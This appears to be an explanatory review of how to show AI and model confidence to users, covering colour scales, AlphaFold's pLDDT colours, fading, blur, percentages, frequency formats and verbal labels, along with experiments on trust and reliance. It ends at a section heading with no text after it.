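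Traffic-light colours are easy to learn, but they also carry meanings the designer may not want. According to research on warning signs that Tak and Toet cite, people see red as riskier than yellow and yellow as riskier than green, and often associate blue with security. But an uncertain output is not necessarily dangerous, or even wrong. If the traveller's "on time" has a confidence of 0.45 and appears in red, the traveller may conclude that the flight will be late, or that something is wrong with it, when the colour only indicates that the model's confidence is low. Green has the opposite problem, since it suggests that someone has checked the output.

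Red and green are also the hues that colour-blind readers most often confuse. Roughly 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have a red–green deficiency, which usually makes the two hues harder, but not impossible, to tell apart. Much of the research on colour scales leaves these readers out. Schloss and colleagues screened all their participants for normal colour vision, so their results don't cover colour-blind readers.

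The usual remedy is to make the scale move steadily from light to dark as the hue changes, so that a reader who can't identify the hue can use the lightness instead. Schloss and colleagues mention earlier recommendations for such "redundant" scales. One example runs from pale yellow through orange to dark red. If this scale is labelled "uncertainty", with dark red for the highest values, it also fits the expectation that darker means more.

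A traffic-light colour scale gets steadily lighter from red to green if the middle colour is orange, but not if it is yellow. Relative luminance, the standard measure for screen colours, runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Pure red is about 0.21, orange 0.37, green 0.72 and yellow 0.93. A reader who relied on lightness would therefore place yellow beyond green instead of between red and green. Tak and Toet's participants liked both versions, so a designer loses little by choosing orange.

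### AlphaFold's confidence colours

Biologists use one colour scale for AI confidence every day. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids, or residues. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, and software uses the score to colour that part of the predicted shape. The standard key has four bands, with thresholds that Prilusky lists in *Template:ModelConfidence* and colours that the University of Texas' *molviz education* describes:

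| Score | Label | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | very high | blue |
| 70 to 90 | confident | light blue |
| 50 to 70 | low | yellow |
| below 50 | very low | orange |

According to EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the AlphaFold database, a protein's backbone and side chains are both typically accurate where the confidence score is above 90. Where the score is between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced. A biologist who only needs the overall fold can therefore use light blue regions, while one studying how a drug fits between side chains may need dark blue ones.

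Like other banded scales, this one exaggerates differences at its thresholds. A residue with a score of 71 is light blue, while one with a score of 69 is yellow. UCSF RBVI's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* (2026), a page from the makers of the ChimeraX molecular viewer, discourages this colour scheme because scores just above 70 look "deceptively more confident" than scores just below. ChimeraX instead blends gradually between colours. Research on maps supports the concern, as Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020) describe in *Uncertainty Visualization* how people treat the area inside a contour line on a hazard map as dangerous and places just outside it as safe.

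A more serious misreading can arise when biologists open a prediction in other software. AlphaFold's files store the confidence score in a field that normally holds the temperature factor, which is higher when an atom's position in an experimentally determined structure is more uncertain or mobile. High values in AlphaFold's files instead indicate greater confidence. The viewer PyMOL has a menu option that colours high values in this field red and low values blue, as Leipzig University's *Color AlphaFold predictions according to the pLDDT value* warns, so the most reliable parts of an AlphaFold prediction turn red. Two other viewers, FirstGlance in Jmol and iCn3D, reverse the colours automatically for these files, according to Proteopedia, so the same region can appear in opposite colours in different programs.

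An orange region is ambiguous even when the colours are the right way round. The protein may be naturally floppy there, with no fixed shape to predict, or it may have a definite shape that AlphaFold lacked the information to find. A biologist who dismissed every orange region as a failed prediction would miss natural floppiness, which is a real property of the protein.

AlphaFold's second confidence display uses a different colour rule. It plots the predicted error in the relative position of each pair of residues. In the example in EMBL-EBI's *PAE a measure of global confidence in AlphaFold predictions*, dark green marks high confidence and pale green marks low confidence. Because the plot is named for error, a reader who expects darker to mean more of the named quantity will read it backwards. All of these warnings come from people who build or teach the tools, and they don't show how many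 biologists make these mistakes.

### Palettes that merge uncertain values

AlphaFold's colours only have to show confidence, because the shape of the protein model shows the prediction. On a map or an image, colour often has to show both the prediction and its uncertainty. Suppose an airline's map colours each airport by its predicted delay. The designer could use hue for the delay and make the colour greyer as the prediction gets less certain. Cartographers call this a bivariate map. With eight levels of delay and four of uncertainty, it needs 32 colours, and many of the greyish ones look alike.

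In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, Correll, Moritz and Heer (2018) proposed merging colours as uncertainty grows, so that the palette doesn't show detail the prediction can't support. The airline's palette might have eight colours at the lowest level of uncertainty, four at the next, two at the next and a single grey at the highest. That makes 15 colours, instead of the 32 needed to show eight at every level. Readers could tell a 20-minute delay from a 30-minute one only where uncertainty is fairly low, and at the highest level both would be the same grey.

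Correll and colleagues tested the idea online with 48 people without colour-vision deficiency, who completed 2,112 trials in total. In one task, participants looked for a place on the map with a given value and uncertainty, such as 0.45 and 0.1. Correll and colleagues report that the two colour dimensions interfered with each other on maps with continuous colours, and that people who had the data and the uncertainty on separate maps were hampered by searching back and forth between them. In the other task, participants placed ships on a map that showed how dangerous each location was and how uncertain that estimate was. They gave uncertainty more weight and were more cautious with the merging palettes than with the traditional bivariate maps.

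For this second task, the *Study Materials* list the average danger and uncertainty of the places people chose, and how much both varied. These measures can show a shift in the criterion, but not whether people became better at telling safe places from dangerous ones.

The designer also decides how much the palette hides. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) objects that whether a palette conceals a doubtful pattern depends on the levels of uncertainty at which its colours merge. To set these levels correctly, the designer would need to know in advance which pattern should disappear, which someone exploring new data doesn't know.

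Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested this objection with an experiment modelled on the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which people look for a digit in a field of coloured dots. Each plate had about 1,000 dots, about a fifth of which formed the digit. Every dot's colour represented an estimate with its own uncertainty. The researchers varied the difference between the digit's values and the background's from 0 to 4, and the standard deviation of each estimate from 1 to 5. A good display of uncertainty should make the digit fade as the estimates become too noisy to support it. The 137 participants, seven of whom were colour-blind or unsure whether they were, each saw 125 plates and reported a digit or "none". The researchers used a colour scale designed to be readable with colour-vision deficiency.

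On the bivariate plates, greyer colours indicated uncertainty, but people saw the digit about as often as on plates that left uncertainty out, however noisy the estimates were. The merging palette hid digits mostly at the highest level of uncertainty, where *Colour Blinded by the Noise* reports that visibility fell to almost zero regardless of how much the digit differed from the background. This hides too much, because with a difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 5, the averages of the two groups of dots are about ten standard errors apart, and an ordinary statistical test would find the digit almost every time.

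With two other designs, people's results came closer to those of the statistical tests. Both designs showed a set of plausible values for each dot instead of an average and a spread. One divided the dot into small pixels, each with a different value, and the other overlaid the values as transparent layers. In both, the digit became gradually harder to see as uncertainty grew, although people missed some digits that the tests detected.

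## Transparency, blur and fading

People usually know less about things they can't see clearly, such as a hill in fog or a face in an out-of-focus photograph, and designers draw on this association when they fade or blur an uncertain output. *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization* (MacEachren, Roth and colleagues, 2012) compared map symbols for different kinds of uncertainty. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2012 results as evidence that fuzziness is among the most intuitive signs of uncertainty in general.

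The association is much weaker when nobody has mentioned uncertainty. In *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2012) showed people charts and maps in which some lines looked hand-drawn, and asked what those lines meant. Only about 12% of the answers had to do with uncertainty. When other participants chose from a list of meanings, 22.0% chose uncertainty for sketchy lines and 22.6% for blurred ones. In both cases, more people chose drawing style than uncertainty, and about 10% took the blur for a glitch. Sketchy lines suggested uncertainty more often in abstract diagrams such as family trees (28.6%) than on rail and utility maps (8.9%), where a wobbly line could show the real course of a track or pipe.

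### How fading works

To fade a mark, software mixes its colour with the colour behind it:

shown colour = α·mark + (1 − α)·background.

Here α is the opacity, from 0 for an invisible mark to 1 for a solid one. Screens commonly store greys as numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). On a white page, a dark grey mark with value 40 at α = 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 255, or about 148. On a black page, it becomes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0, or 20.

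| Opacity α | Grey on a white page | Grey on a black page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 94 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 201 | 10 |

The same loss of confidence makes the mark lighter on a white page and darker on a black one. The steps are much smaller on black because a dark mark is already close to the background color. A designer would normally switch to light text in dark mode, but fading would then darken the text instead of lightening it.

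On a plain page, fading works as a lightness scale. A reader can't tell whether a grey value of 148 is a solid mid-grey or a half-transparent dark grey. On a photograph or a detailed map, the background varies, so one level of confidence can produce many colours. The overlay's pattern also matters. *A Study of Opacity Ranges for Transparent Overlays in 3D Landscapes* (2020) reports that dotted overlays had a narrower usable opacity range than solid or striped ones and needed higher opacities.

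### Whether more opaque means more

People tend to expect more opaque regions to represent larger amounts, but opacity and lightness changed together in the experiments by Schloss and colleagues. Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss separated the two by fading blue or green into a grey of equal lightness. They showed 95 people ten colour grids each, with no legend, and asked which side had more animal sightings. People chose the more opaque side more often than chance, so opacity can affect how people interpret a display even when lightness hardly varies.

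Faint marks can also change decisions. *Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) reports three earlier experiments with the same payoffs as the wildfire experiments on light and dark bands. In the first, 96 people saw the probability in words or on several kinds of map, one of which used a blue overlay that became more transparent as the risk fell. When the maps had nine narrow bands and the probability was 40% to 60%, people evacuated less often with this overlay than with any other display, although staying was the worse choice.

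A second experiment, with 72 people, gave similar results for orange and blue overlays. In the third, with 80 people, black lines around the transparent bands raised evacuation rates slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. This suggests that the faint bands' edges being hard to see isn't the whole explanation. In Matzen's later experiments, the dark background map raised evacuation rates for light bands but made no significant difference for dark ones. This fits the blending formula, because a nearly transparent band takes most of its colour from the background.

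Opacity in these experiments showed the risk itself, not a model's confidence in its risk estimate. But the results suggest how people could misread a faded prediction. For example, if an airline's map fades a circle because the predicted delay is uncertain, travellers may conclude that the delay will be short.

### Blur changes apparent size

Blurring replaces each pixel in an image with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Sharp edges become gradual transitions, so the reader has to decide where a mark ends.

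Blur changes a mark's lightness as well as its apparent size. If a black bar 10 pixels wide on a white page is given a Gaussian blur (one whose weights follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, its centre falls to about 68% of its original darkness and faint traces spread well beyond the old edges. The bar looks about 9 pixels wide to a reader who places each edge where it is half as dark as the original, but about 26 pixels wide to one who includes everything at least 5% as dark.

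Blur is a problem wherever position or width already represents a value. In a bar chart, it obscures the end of the bar, which the reader needs to see to read the value. On a map where larger circles mean longer predicted delays, a blurred circle could suggest a longer or shorter delay than a sharp circle of the same nominal size. Blur is less of a problem for a mark whose size doesn't represent a value, such as a separate confidence symbol.

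### How many levels people can distinguish

Boukhelifa and colleagues tested how finely people can read these marks. They showed 160 people lines with 21 levels of blur, greyness, dashing or sketchiness, with 40 people for each type. Participants estimated each level as a percentage of the strongest one, which stayed on the screen. The researchers then looked for levels whose estimates overlapped little.

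| Type of line | Distinct levels | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 4 | 12.7 |
| Grey | 4 | 12.3 |
| Dashed | 3 | 13.2 |
| Sketchy | 3 to 4 | 16.6 |

They didn't test transparency, but a faded black line on a white page looks the same as a grey one, so four levels is a reasonable guess for that case. People might distinguish more levels if they could compare a line with several samples in a legend.

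People's estimates of blur and greyness also rose more slowly than the actual amounts. According to the researchers' fitted curves, doubling a line's blur made it look about 1.7 times as blurred, and doubling its greyness made it look about 1.6 times as grey. Doubling its sketchiness made it look roughly twice as sketchy. If a designer increases blur in equal steps, the steps will therefore look smaller towards the blurry end, where the doubtful outputs are.

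Errors this large make all four unsuitable for displays from which people must read exact values. Earlier work by Kosara and colleagues, summarised by Boukhelifa and colleagues, also found that people could see that two objects differed in blur but couldn't say by how much or pick out objects with the same blur. They also disliked looking at blurred objects. These marks can convey about three or four bands at most, such as "low", "medium" and "high".

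### Blurred maps and trust

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether blur changes how much people trust a map. Each of their 161 American participants saw six maps of the United States, on topics such as binge drinking and carbon dioxide emissions. Each state had a blue circle whose size showed its value. The circles were all sharp for 82 participants. The other 79 saw circles with three degrees of blur, with a legend that defined blurrier circles as estimates from smaller or more variable samples.

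The values on the maps were real, but the researchers invented the uncertainty so they could control it. On each blurred map, about 70% of the states had the same level of uncertainty. Each participant in the blur group saw two maps with mostly low uncertainty, two with mostly moderate uncertainty and two with mostly high uncertainty.

After each map, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well 12 adjectives described it. The adjectives came from MAPTRUST, a questionnaire that divides trust in a map into two parts. Five adjectives, including "accurate" and "error-free", concern the data. The other seven, including "reliable", "fair" and "honest", concern whether people can depend on the map and whoever made it. The overall trust score was the average of all 12 ratings, rounded to a whole number.

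Compared with participants who saw plain maps, those who saw blurred maps had 63% lower odds of giving a higher trust score. For example, a 50% chance of giving a plain map a score of 5 or more would fall to about 27% with blur. Trust also fell as uncertainty rose. Compared with maps dominated by low uncertainty, the odds of a higher trust score were 53% lower for moderate uncertainty and 68% lower for high uncertainty.

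Trust in maps dominated by low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in plain maps. Estimated trust was still lower (odds ratio 0.61, p = 0.24), and an experiment of this size could have missed a modest drop. The university's article, ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026), omits this result and presents lower trust as the general effect of showing uncertainty.

Ratings fell most for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate", and less for the adjectives about dependability. "Fair" and "honest" showed no significant difference. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people doubted the data without doubting the mapmaker's integrity. This is plausible, but participants rated the maps rather than the mapmaker. Every map also named its data source, such as the Census Bureau, whose reputation may have kept the honesty ratings up. In addition, the researchers analysed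 each adjective separately, and a significant drop for one adjective but not for another doesn't prove that the two drops differ.

### Whether lower trust is a fault

The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that openness will earn trust. Srivastava told ASU News that, from a communication standpoint, "there's no reward for including" uncertainty. Mapmakers who lose trust by showing uncertainty have a reason to hide it, and readers may then treat uncertain estimates as reliable. Blur could also put people off the whole map, including the states with good data.

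But lower trust may be an appropriate response to the display. According to the legend, most estimates on the maps dominated by high uncertainty came from small or variable samples, so participants who believed it had good reason to rate those maps as less accurate. The ratings also fell further as the stated uncertainty rose, as they should if people understand the display.

This second reading fits the results better, but the experiment can't show that trust fell by the right amount, because the uncertainty was invented and there was no true accuracy to compare the ratings with. Participants rated whole maps, so it is unclear whether they doubted the blurred states while still trusting the sharp ones. They made no decisions with the maps, so the results concern trust and not reliance. Blur was also the only encoding tested, so the drop may have come from the information about small samples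 rather than the blur itself, and a margin of error might have had the same effect.

Higher trust does not prove that a display is better. In *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026), people viewed humidity forecasts for two cities. They trusted the forecasts more when they could control how much uncertainty was shown than when they saw a fixed display of the same information, although the forecasts were no more reliable.

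### Legibility

Fading makes text harder to read, especially where confidence is lowest. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for readable web pages, call for a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. On a white page, the dark grey of value 40 has a ratio of about 14.7 at full opacity, about 3.0 at half opacity and about 1.7 at α = 0.25. If a designer sets opacity equal to confidence, every word with a confidence below about 0.63 fails the standard. The traveller's "on time", at 0.7, would pass, but a departure time at 0.5 would not.

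Designers also use fading and blur to show people what they can ignore. Software greys out unavailable buttons, and Kosara and colleagues developed a technique that blurs less important objects in a scene. A traveller used to these conventions may skip a faded departure time, even though it is the part of the answer that most needs checking.

Blurring an image to show uncertainty removes the fine detail a person needs to check the model's output. Suppose a model outlines a tumour on a scan and blurs the scan where the outline is uncertain. The doctor can see which parts of the outline are uncertain, but cannot see the tissue there clearly enough to correct them.

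Setting a minimum opacity keeps text readable but narrows the range available for showing different levels. As α rises from 0.63 to 1, the example grey on a white page darkens from about 120 to 40, which covers little more than a third of the range between white and 40. Boukhelifa and colleagues identified four grey levels in a range from nearly black to nearly white, so readable text may have room for only two.

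A designer can avoid this trade-off by fading something other than the output. The transcription tool by Ha and colleagues fades an underline, not the words. A pale highlight behind black text could become more opaque as confidence falls, so that the most doubtful word gets the strongest mark and stays readable. A doctor reading a scan could switch off a separate overlay to see the original image. Fading the output itself makes more sense when people should disregard a doubtful value than when they should check it.

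## Percentages, frequencies and verbal labels

People can reliably distinguish only about four levels of grey or blur, but readers can tell that 72% is higher than 71%. A percentage also reads the same on a white or black page, doesn't depend on colour vision, and lets a reader compare today's answer with last week's. A traveller with the flight-booking payoffs described earlier can use it directly to decide whether to book, since booking is worthwhile at 70% but not at 60%.

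A percentage can look more exact than the estimate behind it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained a model to tell skin cancers from harmless moles. In their example, recalibration lowered the model's confidence for an image from 82% to 72%. Even after recalibration, the model's probabilities differed from the actual rates by an average of about six percentage points on 50 test images, so the last digit of "72%" means very little.

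### What a percentage is a percentage of

A percentage is useful only to a reader who knows what it measures. The conflicting interpretations that Warren and colleagues heard from their eight interviewees would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains ten claims and is marked "85%". Someone who takes this as the chance that the whole answer is right may accept all of it. Someone who takes it as the share of the answer that is accurate will expect one or two false claims and may look for them. If it is the share that came from a cited source, it doesn't show whether that source is right. The participant who thought that high confidence meant the system had double-checked its answer saw no need to check it again.

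Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the system had calculated them. Some thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a number for a complicated or medical one. One 17-year-old wanted 100% confidence for anything involving his health, though that figure would rarely be justified. Several saw confidence mainly as a guide to how much checking they should do themselves. All eight were under 30, so older users may think differently.

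Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when the chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at its sources. This may be partly because few chatbots display a confidence score, so people have had little chance to use one.

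### Ratings of marked chatbot answers

In the experiment, each of 5,151 American chatbot users saw one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer, and had to look at it for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering the plant every day, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

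The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six displays:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
- the same words in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the answer's sources
- source icons together with more or less assured wording
- no mark

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

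Across the four displays that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. This difference of 0.15 is small, given that the percentages shown for high and low confidence were 55 points apart. It is about the same as the difference between right and wrong answers, which people also rated 3.77 and 3.62. High confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones. In signal detection terms, the confidence marks shifted people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. The marks could hardly have improved sensitivity, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

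Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw a high or low label trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw a percentage (d = 0.132). If you picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the label would have the higher trust rating about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who saw the answer alone.

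This advantage contrasts with the interviews, where most people preferred percentages. The interviewees compared several designs side by side, while each person in the experiment saw only one, which may explain the difference. The result may also depend on the two percentages chosen. "30%" could sound worse than "low", and "95%" might have earned more trust than "high". The experiment can't separate a general effect of numbers from the effect of these two percentages.

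Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to trust. Correctness mattered far more, with a difference of 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. On average, trust fell by 1.4 points when the answer was wrong and rose by about half a point when it was right. Trust also fell further after high confidence than after low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident mistakes more harshly, and they recommend conservative confidence marks for that reason. The explanation is plausible, but confident answers also tended to get better ratings at first, so trust had further to fall.

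They also suggest that confidence marks had less effect on medical answers, but the analysis of accuracy ratings found no significant evidence that the effect of confidence depended on the topic. People trusted medical answers less overall. Participants did not have to act on an answer or decide whether to check it, so the small differences in ratings may not carry over to reliance.

### Believing a number and acting on it

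Earlier experiments did measure reliance. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Each worker saw eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between that prediction and a model's. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

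Half of the workers also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers chose cases so that the model's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Workers who didn't see the confidence were about equally willing to use the model's prediction at every level, but those who did see it used the prediction much more often when confidence was above 80%. This happened even among workers who had to decide whether to use the prediction without seeing it.

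Workers now relied on the model more when its confidence was higher, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. On their own, workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was high, workers usually agreed with it already, so displaying its confidence could change few answers. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for workers too. If a model is right on only 55% of a group of yes/no cases, rejecting its answers helps only people who are right on more than 55% of them. These workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Displaying confidence is more likely to improve decisions when people have relevant information that the model lacks.

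Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, distinguished belief in a model's prediction from willingness to follow it. In their experiment, 1,224 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The model's confidence was between 0.5 and 0.8 for some workers and between 0.8 and 1 for others. The researchers explained that this was the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. They also told some workers that the model had been right on 60% of earlier cases, and others that it had been right on 90%. After 20 predictions, some workers learned that the model had been right on 55% of them, and others that it had been right on 95%.

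Among workers whose model turned out to be 55% accurate, those with the high-confidence version thought its predictions were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right than those with the low-confidence version. This effect is fairly large (d = 0.72), though the midpoints of the two confidence ranges are 25 points apart. There was no reliable evidence that high confidence made workers follow the predictions more often, and it didn't raise their general trust in the model.

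Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may change their answer only when their belief in the model's prediction passes a threshold. In the flight-booking example, booking is worthwhile above about 64%, so a traveller would change their decision if their estimate rose from 60% to 67%, but not if it rose from 70% to 77%. Rechkemmer and Yin also suggest that workers may have used the confidence score as a starting point for their own estimate, since both were numbers from 0 to 1.

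Observed accuracy had a much larger effect on behaviour. In the second set of 20 cases, every version of the model made the same predictions, 16 of which were right. Workers who had seen the model get 95% right in the first set switched to its predictions considerably more often than those who had seen it get 55% right (d = 0.75). Confidence no longer had any detectable effect on switching. But 20 cases are weak evidence of a model's accuracy, since one that is right 80% of the time would get at least 19 of them right about 7% of the time.

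Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that their result differs from the 2020 result of Zhang and colleagues because confidence may matter more when people have no other information about performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the workers in the 2020 study also learned the model's accuracy on practice cases and got feedback after every decision. Those workers also saw confidence vary widely from case to case, while each worker in the speed-dating experiment saw only the lower or the upper range. People who see both "6 out of 10" and "9 out of 10" can treat them differently, but a steady run of high scores gives them little reason to accept one prediction and reject the next.

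Percentages can also have little effect when people can easily check the output. In *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), 500 people searched a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic, most with help from an AI system that suggested relevant posts. Adding confidence percentages had no measurable effect on how often people used the suggestions or how much they trusted the system. Participants could read any post by moving the pointer over it, so they may not have needed a number to judge its relevance.

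### Frequencies, dot plots and animated outcomes

A frequency format expresses a probability as a count, such as "7 out of 10". It can also make clear what the number refers to. "7 out of 10 flights like this one leave on time" avoids some of the ambiguity of "70%", although the traveller still has to guess what makes flights alike. The same information can also appear as a set of dots or as an animation:

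| Format | What the traveller sees | What the traveller can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70%" | one probability, if a legend explains it |
| Frequency | "7 out of 10 flights like this one leave on time" | the probability and the group it describes |
| Dot plot | 20 dots along a scale of possible delays | the chance of a delay of any given length |
| Animated outcomes | one possible departure after another | how much outcomes vary, and whether they vary together |

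Each dot in the dot plot stands for a 5% chance. Suppose "on time" means less than 15 minutes late, and 14 of the 20 dots are below that limit, so the chance of being on time is 70%. Another three dots are between 15 and 45 minutes. A traveller with 45 minutes to spare before a connection can count 17 dots and see an 85% chance of reaching the gate in time, which the single figure of 70% doesn't show. However, the dot plot takes up more space, and the model has to predict a range of delays instead of just "on time" or "late".

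Hypothetical outcome plots are animations that show one possible outcome per frame. They are especially useful when outcomes are linked. Suppose two flights each have a 30% chance of being late. If their delays are independent, both will be late 9% of the time, but if the same storm causes every delay, both will be late 30% of the time. A traveller shown only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, but one watching an animation can see whether the flights tend to be late in the same frames.

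Kale, Nguyen and colleagues tested such animations in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, using a task adapted from a New York Times graphic about jobs reports. Online workers saw a noisy series of figures and judged which of two trends had probably produced it. People using animations identified the right trend from weaker evidence than people using error bars or a static display of many possible lines. In earlier work that they summarise, animations also helped people estimate joint probabilities, such as the chance that two flights are both late, but error bars were better for estimating the average of widely spread values.

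These displays showed data, not a model's confidence. Animation could also mislead people who watch only briefly. If the frames are random draws and the true rate of late departures is three in ten, a traveller who watches only ten frames has about a 15% chance of seeing no more than one late departure.

### Frequencies in a skin-cancer task

Cao and colleagues compared frequencies directly with percentages. They recruited 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer and showed each of them 15 images, three of which were cancers. Participants made a diagnosis, stated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, saw the model's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis and confidence. They got no feedback between cases. Each participant saw one of four displays, which for the example image were:

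- no confidence information
- the raw percentage, 82
- the recalibrated percentage, 72
- a recalibrated frequency: of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign

When their first answer differed from the model's, people who saw the frequency were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher. Neither percentage had this effect. Recalibration alone therefore made no visible difference, perhaps because it changed the displayed numbers by only about eight points on average.

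The frequency also affected people's confidence in their own answers. When the model agreed with a participant's wrong answer and the participant kept it, confidence rose by about 13 points with no display and 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency. When participants at first disagreed with the model and ended up with the right answer, their confidence fell by about 13 points with the recalibrated percentage and rose by about one with the frequency. The frequency seems to have made people less likely to treat the model's agreement as proof that they were right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that an AI system's certainty can affect people's confidence in their own decisions. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

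People who saw the frequency did not feel they understood the model's confidence any better. They rated their understanding at 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the recalibrated percentage and 3.3 for the raw one. The differences were not significant. People's ratings of their own understanding may therefore not show which display they use best.

It isn't clear that the frequency format caused the improvement, because the numbers were different too. If a model gives each of 100 images a 72% chance of being benign, it will normally call all 100 benign and be right on about 72 of them. Cao and colleagues' formula instead assumes that the model calls only 72 of them benign and is right on 72% of those, which gives 51. This in effect squares the confidence. A confidence of 95% becomes a count of 90 and one of 60% becomes 36, so a gap of 35 points grows to 54. People may have responded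 to the wider gap rather than the use of counts. A fairer test would compare "72%" with "right on 72 out of 100 similar images".

None of the displays prevented overreliance. When the model was wrong and a participant had started with the right answer, the participant switched to the wrong answer in 46 of 86 cases, or 53%. (The paper's discussion gives 73%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The rates were:

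| Display | Switched to the wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Recalibrated percentage | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Recalibrated frequency | 12 of 21 | 57% |

These differences are not significant, and with so few cases the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Cao and colleagues suggest that overreliance persisted because the participants were novices. They were right only 53% of the time on their own, compared with 80% for the model, so they had good reason to defer to it in general. The model's mistakes were also hard to spot from its confidence. It was wrong on three images, with raw confidence scores of 94%, 82% and 64%. The image scored at 94% showed a cancer that 86% of participants had identified on their own. After they saw the model's answer, only 46% still called it cancer. The frequency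 display encouraged people to rely more on confident predictions, which would have made this mistake more likely.

### What "likely" and "very confident" mean

Verbal labels avoid false precision and may be easier to understand at a glance, but people attach different probabilities to the same words. Warren and colleagues cite research from 1983 to 2025 on how people interpret verbal expressions of probability, and note that people differ widely in what they consider "very confident". One traveller might take "likely to leave on time" to mean 60% and another 80%. With the flight-booking payoffs, the first should decline and the second should book, although both saw the same label and reasoned correctly from their interpretation of it.

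Designers also use the same words for different ranges. In *LLM-FACETS*, a token probability of 0.65 is "High", while in AlphaFold's standard key a score of 65 out of 100 is "low". The two scores measure different things, so neither label is necessarily wrong, but a biologist who uses both tools can't assume that "high" means the same thing in each.

Verbal labels also have the drawbacks of colour bands. A "high" label that covers 80% to 100% may be precise enough for choosing a restaurant but not for setting a drug dose.

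Unlike a label, which is displayed separately, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is part of the chatbot's answer. Hedges can have a similar weakness, however. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by pairing the word with a number, as in "high (85%)". Readers can then see what the designer means by "high", and the word helps those who are unsure whether 85% is good for this kind of system. The display still needs to explain what the 85% measures. If the developers have checked enough past answers, they could write, "Of 100 answers with this mark, about 85 were correct." This wording rules out reading the figure as meaning that 85% of each answer is accurate, or that someone has already checked the answer on the screen.

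## Experiments that compare several encodings

In 2012, MacEachren and colleagues asked people which map symbols most intuitively suggested uncertainty. According to the summary in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026), people found blur and distance from the centre of a target the most intuitive, transparency moderately intuitive, and hue much less so. More blur or transparency also suggested more uncertainty, whereas hue had no natural direction.

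Such ratings show which marks people readily accept as signs of uncertainty, but not whether people act differently when they see a blurred icon than when they read the word "low". An arbitrary mark with a clear legend might work just as well as an intuitive one, and an intuitive mark might still lead people to the wrong choice. MacEachren and colleagues also tested separate symbols, so their ratings may not hold for blur or fading applied to a chart.

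### A power shut-off task

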